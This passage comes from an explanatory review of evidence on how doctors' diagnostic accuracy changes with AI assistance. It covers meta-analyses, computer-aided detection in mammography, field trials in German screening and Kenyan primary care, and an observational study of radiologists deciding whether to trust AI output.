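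Automating a case also means losing any information that only the doctor has, such as the missing cough in the pneumonia example. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applies the same three options to data from 159 of the radiologists, but it uses only readings made without clinical history, so it can't measure this loss. A radiologist may also notice a problem that the AI isn't designed to detect, such as a different lung disease on an X-ray taken to look for tuberculosis.

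The time saved may be smaller than it appears, because Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time. If AI could decide 49% of cases for each of two unrelated findings, only 24% of X-rays would need no radiologist, and that share would shrink with each additional finding.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake in a case no doctor had read. AI tools approved for clinical decisions in the US usually support a doctor instead of working alone. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest a clinical certification pathway for AI systems, which Rajpurkar says might involve independent bodies alongside the FDA. Certification could help show whether a system is safe enough to use, but it wouldn't by itself settle who is liable when the system misses a cancer.

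### What a prospective test would need

To find out whether dividing cases works, researchers would need a trial in which doctors don't read the automated cases. They would have to fix the rule for dividing cases in advance, then randomly assign patients to unassisted reading, assisted reading or the divided system. Without the assisted group, the trial couldn't test the claim that separate roles work better than assistance. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that also measure efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and later outcomes.

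The hardest part would be finding the AI's mistakes among patients it had cleared, since no doctor would have looked at their images. Researchers could follow these patients or ask radiologists to review a random sample later. To show with 95% confidence that the AI missed cancer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared patients, they would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no cancers.

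## Meta-analyses of doctor and AI combinations

An experiment with one AI system and one set of cases can't show what usually happens when people work with AI. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and looks for conditions under which the results are better or worse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The meta-analysis included only experiments that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

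### The main results

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Humans with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever of the two scored higher | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
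| The AI, where it scored higher (249 results) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Humans, where they scored higher (121 results) | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People performed their tasks better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than people, and better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI.

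Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with AI scored 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with AI scored 90%. People could have reached 69% on the reviews by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements, but following it at random would not have raised their accuracy on the birds above the 81% they scored alone.

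However, the pooled pattern could appear even if people judged the AI equally well in both situations. Suppose a doctor adopts 60% of useful corrections and 15% of harmful ones. If she scores 80 alone and the AI scores 90, as in the invented example used earlier, AI raises her score to about 88, which is still below the AI's. Now swap their scores, so that she starts at 90 and the AI offers only 5 useful corrections and 15 harmful ones. Her score rises to almost 91, higher than either scored alone, because she starts with more correct answers and not because she judges the AI any better.

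### Why the better partner is a hard baseline

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should be involved at all if she can beat her unaided score just by copying a more accurate AI. Comparing the combination with the better of the two working alone avoids this problem, but the better one is chosen after the results are known. Vaccaro and colleagues chose whichever had the higher average score in each experiment, and that score may have been higher partly by luck.

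Suppose that doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points. Over many such experiments, the score of doctors with AI will average 80%, but the higher of the other two scores will average 81.7%, because picking the higher score favors upward measurement errors. Doctors with AI then appear to lose 1.7 points when there is no real loss. The bias shrinks to 0.9 points if the true accuracies of doctors alone and AI alone differ by 2 points, and to 0.2 points if they differ by 5.

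If each partner's score had a standard error of 0.2 in units of *g*, roughly what 25 participants would give, the bias could reach 0.11, about half the pooled loss of 0.23. It would be this large only if the two partners were equally good in every experiment. It would be smaller where the same people worked with and without AI, because some of the same chance error would affect both scores.

This bias is too small to explain the loss of 0.54 where the AI scored higher. The gain of 0.46 where humans scored higher may be an underestimate, since those humans may have scored higher by chance. Researchers could avoid this bias by using half of the cases to identify the better partner and the other half to make the comparison.

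Comparing a doctor-AI combination with whichever of the two is more accurate alone isn't always the right test, even when the comparison is unbiased. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the law or safety concerns may rule out using AI alone, in which case the comparison with unaided humans matters more. A doctor may also be worth involving if she prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if she lowers average accuracy.

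### Publication bias

Vaccaro and colleagues checked for publication bias, which arises when disappointing results are less likely to be published. They used Egger's test, which measures whether less precise experiments tend to report larger effects. They found no sign of bias in the comparison with the better partner (*p* = 0.44), but clear signs in the comparison with humans alone (*p* = 0.002). They did not correct for it, so the true average gain over humans alone is probably smaller than 0.64.

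They suggest that the two comparisons differ because researchers and journals are mostly interested in whether AI helps people. An experiment in which AI helps people can look like a success even if those people would have done better by copying the AI.

### What the data show about medicine

Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how many of the 106 experiments were medical or give a separate estimate for medicine. Their data include several studies of doctors, such as those by Tschandl and colleagues on skin lesions and Reverberi and colleagues on colonoscopy. The supplement to the meta-analysis gives results for groups of experiments that resemble medical diagnosis in some way.

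| Type of experiment | Compared with the better partner | Compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) | +0.84 (0.64 to 1.03) |
| Deep learning models | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | +0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) |
| Simpler models | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | +0.58 (0.42 to 0.75) |
| Yes-or-no answers | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | +0.56 (0.40 to 0.72) |
| Choice among several categories | +0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | +0.70 (0.52 to 0.88) |
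| Expert participants | −0.23 (−0.51 to 0.04) | +0.67 (0.51 to 0.83) |

The overall loss therefore doesn't clearly apply to images or to deep learning, which most current software for reading medical images uses. But the image tasks also include birds and satellite photographs, and the intervals are wide enough to include a small loss. The groups also overlap, so the differences could come from the type of model, the type of task or something else. For experts, the printed *p* values don't match the intervals, but the estimate for non-experts is also −0.23.

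Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that most of the experiments predate the most capable language models and that many used simple classifiers. The averages may therefore not describe work with current systems. But better AI will outperform doctors on more tasks, and when the AI outperformed the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

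Only three experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of the task, as Rajpurkar and Topol recommend for radiology. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the final assessment. Its accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the AI without feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. Across the three experiments, the average gain over the better of the human or AI alone was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) included zero.

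### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can't easily learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included such feedback. The typical experiment had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice.

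People with AI scored 0.12 higher than whichever of the two did better alone in experiments with feedback, and 0.17 lower in experiments without it. Neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap between experiments with and without feedback was larger when people also saw an explanation of the AI's output. They then scored 0.30 higher with feedback (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) and 0.31 lower without it (−0.48 to −0.11). One interpretation is that people learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

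None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. Still, the idea fits the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues don't describe any feedback on individual cases, and the radiologists didn't improve with practice. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable. Hospitals may find it hard to provide useful feedback because many patients never have a definitive test.

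### Doctors using language models

Feuerriegel, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies in which 498 physicians made 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with a language model were more accurate than those without one (*g* = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29).

This average is compatible with the best-known trial of GPT-4, which found no significant benefit. The confidence interval in that trial implies that doctors' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so its 2-point difference is a *g* of about 0.2. Everett and colleagues found a 9.9-point advantage for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, which is a *g* of about 0.9 by the same calculation. Both studies used the same vignettes and a GPT-4 model, so the average is a poor guide to how much a particular way of using a model will help.

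A *g* of 0.20 is also hard to convert into a number of extra correct diagnoses, because the answer depends on which standard deviation was used. If it was the standard deviation of doctors' average scores, and that is again 11 points, the gain is about 2 percentage points. If it was the standard deviation of single answers scored as right or wrong, which is close to 50 points when about half are right, the gain is about 10 percentage points.

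*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers documentation and time as well as diagnosis. Clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. The three studies that measured time found an average difference of 0.4 minutes (interval −4.2 to +5.0). Their *I*², the share of variation that chance doesn't explain, was 70%. Language models improved the quality of documentation, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

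Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise this meta-analysis and another from 2026 in *AI Consilium*. They write that clinicians using language models outperformed unaided clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, but that the effects varied and the risks of bias and publication bias were substantial. If studies with disappointing results are missing, the true average benefit is smaller than the published one.

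### Pooled results for image reading

Several of the meta-analyses of assisted image reading described earlier each cover a single task, and their results differ too much for an average across tasks to describe any of them well. Pooled sensitivity was higher with AI for fractures and lung nodules on CT, but radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms did not improve significantly.

A broader meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies of humans and AI working together in health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the meta-analysis found AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both unaided clinicians and AI alone less often than expected. This agrees with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues across many fields.

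Liu and colleagues also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Xu and colleagues, in a randomised comparison, found no clear advantage for either order of advice. Studies that use different procedures usually differ in other ways too, so an average difference between them is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups in one study.

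### Where averages and single experiments disagree

In the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues published, doctors with AI assistance were more accurate than both doctors alone and the AI alone only where the doctors had been more accurate than the AI before assistance. This agrees with the meta-analysis.

The chest X-ray experiment is harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis. When the AI outperformed people in the meta-analysis, they gained an average of 0.73 over working alone, but the radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that outperformed most of them. Such exceptions are to be expected, because if the true effects follow a normal distribution, the variation that Vaccaro and colleagues report implies no gain, or a loss, in about one in ten situations where the AI is stronger.

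The meta-analysis and the reader studies also seem to conflict on experience. Experts and non-experts gained almost equally in the meta-analysis (0.67 and 0.63), whereas novices usually gained more in reader studies. Despite their small samples, reader studies are better suited to showing how experience affects the gain, because they compare novices and experts on the same cases with the same AI, while the meta-analysis compares people who mostly did different tasks with different AI systems.

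An average can also hide opposite effects. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference and suggested that researchers give them less attention. But Xu and colleagues found that with explanations, lay people benefited more from correct advice and were harmed more by wrong advice. These effects could cancel out in a meta-analysis.

The results also vary widely, which limits what a hospital can learn from the averages. In the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone, *I*² was 97.7%. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% of all effects are gains. In decision tasks where researchers measured accuracy, 44% of the results were gains.

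Some of this apparent variation comes from chance in the choice of cases. Some experiments used 15 images and others 500, but Vaccaro and colleagues weighted results only by the variation between participants. An unusually easy or difficult set of 15 images therefore counts as a real difference between experiments in their model. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) methods are designed to avoid this problem.

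A hospital can't use the average effect to predict how a particular tool will affect a particular doctor, but it can at least use its own past cases to check whether the tool or its doctors are more accurate.

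## Accuracy after AI enters clinical practice

Once hospitals use an AI system in routine care, researchers can use medical records to compare diagnoses made with and without it. These diagnoses are made under conditions that laboratory studies reproduce poorly: disease occurs at its usual rate, doctors work at their normal pace, and mistakes have consequences for patients.

Clinical records can mislead researchers about how AI affects accuracy. Hospitals that buy AI may differ from those that don't, and doctors may use it more for some patients than for others, so a difference in accuracy may have other causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the AI at random, but they often study systems that hospitals have already introduced. Most patients with a negative result have no further tests, so a disease that the doctor missed may never appear in the records. If a doctor saw the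 AI's output before making a diagnosis, the records can't show what she would have concluded without it.

### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. Use was low until Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

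*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covers 43 mammography centres from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years, which allowed a before-and-after comparison at the same centres. NEJM Clinician reports that the data covered 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after centres introduced CAD, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer.

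Biopsies rose by 19.7% with computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, but the cancer detection rate didn't change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that the rise in sensitivity wasn't significant and that overall accuracy across the 43 centres was lower with CAD than without it.

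Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet's group in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity and only slightly increased how often women had to come back for more tests. Fenton's data also came from the first years of CAD, when many radiologists were new to it and most mammograms were still on film.

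Lehman and colleagues addressed both problems by studying digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. They had data on 323,973 women and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Of the radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 read some mammograms with it and some without.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
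| **All 271 radiologists** | | |
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **The 107 who read both ways** | | |
| Mammograms | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

None of these differences was significant for the whole group. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change this, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

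The comparison among the 107 radiologists removes differences in skill between users and non-users, and it suggests that CAD did harm. The odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). But this result is based on few cancers. If cancer was as common in these radiologists' unassisted mammograms as in all unassisted ones, those mammograms included only about 225 cancers, and the gap of 6.3 percentage points amounts to about 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and they acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms.

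CAD could plausibly do harm because radiologists may look less carefully where the software marks nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had left them unmarked, which is the omission error described above.

CAD also produced far more false marks than useful ones. Lehman and colleagues calculate that CAD would at best help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to act on the mark for that cancer and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

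CAD showed no gain in sensitivity, even though the way researchers count missed cancers should have favored it. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms) than without it (0.9). This early cancer is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. When a radiologist misses such a slow-growing cancer, the miss often isn't counted, because the cancer causes no symptoms within a year. Suppose a radiologist finds eight cancers without CAD and two more appear during the year, for a sensitivity of 80%. If CAD helps her find one additional slow-growing cancer, her sensitivity rises to 9/11, or 82%, even though she still misses the same two.

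CAD could still help some radiologists even if it doesn't improve accuracy on average. Bradley Erickson, who directs an AI laboratory at the Mayo Clinic, says in Orenstein's article *Proceed With Caution* (2024) that CAD helped nonspecialists but often made experts less accurate. Lehman and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on the radiologists' experience.

They estimated that CAD cost the US more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on their results, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for CAD.

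The one large randomised trial that they mention is reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It randomly assigned 31,057 women to test whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. That comparison matters in countries where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but it doesn't show what CAD adds to a single reader.

### What has changed since

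Current mammography software is much more accurate than CAD was. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each one. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram.

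Some systems also interrupt radiologists much less than CAD did. The "safety net" in software from Vara, a German company, alerts a radiologist only after she has called a mammogram unsuspicious, and only if the AI has classified it as highly suspicious. In the German screening programme, radiologists saw this alert for about 9 in 1,000 women, whereas CAD typically made several marks on each woman's mammograms. Because the alerts are rare, a radiologist can examine each one carefully, and she has already formed her own opinion when she sees it.

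AI can also act as an extra reader. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists read cases as usual, and AI could send cases for another review. This found additional cancers, and the first two readers saw no AI output that could have misled them.

For these reasons, the results for CAD don't predict how accurate radiologists will be with current AI, but they show that software can gain approval and spread to most of a country's screening before anyone finds out that it doesn't help.

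### How often radiologists accept an alert

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how radiologists responded to alerts from Vara's AI software in the PRAIM study. Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts. They accepted 1,077 (48%) and dismissed the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 women returning for more tests and to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every five accepted alerts.

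Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because two radiologists read every mammogram and the second may have noticed some of them.

Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed alerts were correct. If cancer was as common among them as among the accepted ones, radiologists dismissed about 220 cancers and couldn't tell correct alerts from false ones. If none of the women with dismissed alerts had cancer, every dismissal was correct. Either is consistent with an acceptance rate of 48%, so a log of responses alone can't reveal automation bias or neglect. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see who develops cancer.

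The acceptance rate may also differ in hospitals where radiologists have to use the AI. In PRAIM, they could choose whether to use it for each mammogram. Some used the AI software mainly for mammograms it had already labelled as normal and read the rest with their usual software.

Radiologists and AI disagreed much less about pulmonary embolism. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study of 32,501 CT scans at Northwell Health, a US hospital system. Results from Aidoc's software matched the radiologist's on 97.8% of the scans, leaving about 715 disagreements. An expert panel sided with the radiologist in 89% of disagreements, according to RT Medical, and the AI's sensitivity was 85%.

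By these figures, always accepting the AI's answer would have corrected about 80 of the radiologists' mistakes and introduced about 640 new ones, so the radiologists were right in most of their disagreements with the system. Agreement was 93.75% for positive scans. If that means scans the AI called positive, radiologists disagreed with about 6% of them, and most disagreements were about clots that the radiologists saw and the AI missed.

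A radiologist's agreement with the AI doesn't show that the radiologist relied on it. A panel that reviews only their disagreements can't find the scans that both misread.

In their second year with AI, the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed still rejected 12% of flags for the same disease. A hospital can't tell whether a rejection rate of 6% or 12% is better without knowing how many of those flags were correct.

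### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used random assignment during ordinary care to study AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a one-year internship.

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes in the background at several points in a visit, such as when she enters a diagnosis. A green signal means it has found no problem. A yellow signal offers advice that she can choose to read, and a red one opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits.

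Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians in each clinic, 57 of 106 in total. The abstract reports 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, but the two groups add up to 39,579. AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could see the warnings they would have received, which is unusually good information about what happens without AI.

Most patients had no definitive diagnosis, so 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for the diagnosis counted as an error. In the main part of the study, which began in March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%). The published figures imply that errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it, or one fewer error for every 18 patients.

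The benefit was smaller in the first month, when clinicians often left visits "in red", meaning that the last signal in at least one category was still a red warning.

| | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, with AI | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Left in red, without AI | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |

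Penda responded by appointing experienced users at each clinic to help their colleagues, coaching clinicians individually, and showing them how their "left in red" rate compared with others'. Korom and colleagues credit this support with much of the improvement. But Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, when red warnings didn't appear reliably. The study can't separate the effect of the support from that of the software fixes, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

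Longer notes may account for some of the reduction in errors. Clinicians with AI wrote more, and the physicians who rated the diagnoses saw only the notes. If a clinician records more symptoms, the same diagnosis may look better supported. Visits also took longer with AI (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), so some of the reduction may come from clinicians spending more time with patients.

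Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether the diagnosis was wrong. Their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't undermine the result as a preference among raters for fuller notes would. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

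### The follow-up trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested AI Consult again in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, did not differ significantly between the groups. When experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), which supports the earlier result.

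However, AI made no clear difference to how often clinicians diagnosed two conditions that the researchers tracked separately. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. They diagnosed malnutrition in 38% of young children, compared with 36% for clinicians without AI. These rates depend less than the ratings do on how well clinicians write notes, which is a reason to doubt that the better ratings entirely reflect more accurate diagnoses. They are not decisive, because a higher rate of diagnosis isn't necessarily more accurate and the malnutrition analysis included only 250 children.

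Unlike PRAIM, the trial also reports on the quality of the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since clinicians completely ignored the advice in fewer than a quarter of cases, they must have followed part of it in many of the responses judged unjustified. This apparent automation neglect may sometimes have been justified, because the clinicians had seen the patients, while the experts were judging from records. A clinician may have had a good reason that she didn't write down, like the radiologist who knows that her patient has no cough.

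### When AI drafts the report

Some newer systems, such as Aidoc's First Read, draft the radiology report for the radiologist to correct. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, describes an evaluation of First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays when clinicians used the drafts.

Yesil doesn't say who ran the evaluation or how they judged discrepancies (disagreements between a report and another reading), and both affect how much the result means. If the second reader also saw the AI's draft, the two could agree more often because both accepted the same mistake. An independent reader who hadn't seen the draft would provide a much better test. It also matters whether the researchers assigned the drafts at random, because radiologists might otherwise have used them mainly for easy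 scans.

The percentages also don't show how many reports improved. If 4% of CT reports had a significant discrepancy without AI (an invented figure), a 45% reduction would lower that to 2.2%, or 18 fewer such reports per 1,000.

Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given First Read "breakthrough" status for drafting chest X-ray reports. This status is meant to speed up development and review. It isn't an approval or evidence that the product makes radiologists more accurate.

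An earlier study of AI-drafted X-ray reports found a benefit for speed but not for accuracy. Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested the drafts in routine work, and Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that documentation efficiency rose 15.5% with no loss of clinical accuracy. If First Read's results hold up, they would be considerably better.

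### Why field and laboratory results differ

Early laboratory studies of CAD were encouraging, but they measured the accuracy of the AI alone. Lehman and colleagues point out that these studies measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. A later reader study of mammograms from the DMIST trial tested radiologists using CAD and found no effect on their interpretations, much as Lehman and colleagues found in practice. The early results therefore seemed to conflict with those from practice partly because they did not measure how radiologists performed with CAD.

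Prevalence probably explains some of the rest. In the optimistic calculation above, a screening radiologist gets one useful CAD mark for every 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. If half the women in a laboratory study had cancer, the same software would produce about 100 useful marks per 1,000 women, or one for every 20 to 40 false ones. Radiologists therefore have more reason to take a mark seriously in the laboratory. Knowing that they are in a study may also change how they read.

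Doctors often discount good advice from AI, both in the laboratory and in practice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved only part of the way towards the AI's predictions, and clinicians in Kenya usually followed only part of the advice they got from AI. Experiments with planted errors concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, so they seem to show clinicians following AI too readily. The same clinician can follow too much bad advice while also discounting good advice.

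Experiments and clinical practice differ most in how much doctors' behaviour can change. Most experiments last for one or a few sessions, whereas clinicians at Penda halved the share of visits they left in red within weeks, with the help of coaching and faster software. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate what a well-supported tool can do. But Penda had years of experience with digital tools and worked hard to get clinicians to use this one, so a clinic that only installs it might get results closer to those of Penda's first month.

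The AI's own accuracy can also change after a hospital starts using it. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care, they had to adjust its threshold because the new cases differed from the earlier ones. Raym Geis, a radiologist quoted by Orenstein, says that every AI tool becomes less trustworthy over time and that some fail without anyone noticing. Updates can change accuracy too. Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models, so the 48% acceptance rate is an average over several versions.

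## Interviews, surveys and liability experiments on why doctors follow or ignore AI

Hospital records show that radiologists in German breast screening dismissed about half of the AI's alerts, but the records don't show why. To find out, researchers watch doctors at work, interview them and send them questionnaires. They also ask people to judge doctors in hypothetical lawsuits, because fear of being sued may affect whether doctors follow AI.

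Interviews, surveys and liability experiments can reveal doctors' reasons, time pressures and incentives, but not whether AI makes diagnoses more accurate, because they don't score doctors' answers against a reference standard. Doctors may also misjudge their own reasons, or give reasons that make them look careful.

### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists explained much of their reasoning aloud because they were often teaching students and residents.

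All three departments used neural-network AI that did not explain its results. The radiologist formed her own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the two differed in most cases.

| Task | What the AI showed | What the radiologist could check | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on CT | Circles around suspected nodules | Many image slices, contrast settings, earlier scans | Examined the area and often changed her answer |
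| Breast cancer on mammograms | Shapes around suspected cancers | Eight images, earlier mammograms, medical history | Looked briefly and dismissed the AI's result |
| Bone age on a hand X-ray | An age in years and months | One X-ray and a textbook | Looked again and kept her answer |

The lung radiologists used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". They zoomed in on the area the AI had marked, scrolled through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and compared it with earlier scans. One radiologist examined three marks on areas he hadn't reported, accepted two and rejected the third. Another rejected two marks after recognising them as normal parts of the ribcage. When the AI failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged and phoned the technician before reluctantly writing her report without it.

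Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They complained that the AI marked harmless scars and calcium deposits, and they quickly dismissed marks on tissue they had already judged normal. They also disregarded the AI when it marked nothing. One said she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the AI classified the area as normal. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area the AI hadn't marked, which a colleague later judged benign.

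To estimate bone age, radiologists compare an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook images spaced a year apart. They couldn't understand how the AI arrived at a figure such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist estimated that a boy's bone age was between 8 and 9, while the AI's estimate was close to 10. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate. Such disagreements may have mattered little, because in published tests the AI's results matched radiologists' on whether bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. A difference of several months rarely changes whether a child's bone age is normal.

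Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to interrogate AI when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time and when they have other evidence to check it against. But the three departments they studied differed in all these ways and used different software, so the study can't separate these explanations. The mammography AI may also have deserved less attention. General hostility to AI probably doesn't explain the differences, since attitudes were similarly positive in all three departments. They lacked full patient follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI led to worse diagnoses.

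### Why disagreements take time to resolve

A radiologist can ask a colleague who disagrees what they noticed, but she has to guess why AI marked a spot if it gives no reason. One breast radiologist couldn't see why the software had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical to her.

When an AI does not show what its result is based on, a doctor cannot tell how much its evidence overlaps with her own, so she has to examine the image again to find out whether the AI reacted to something she missed.

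Doctors usually consult a colleague only when they are unsure, but AI advice comes with every case, including easy ones. If checking the AI's marks took 30 seconds per patient (an invented figure), a radiologist with 100 patients a day would spend 50 minutes on checks. If most checks don't change her answer, skipping them is an understandable response to the workload, although she will miss some correct advice.

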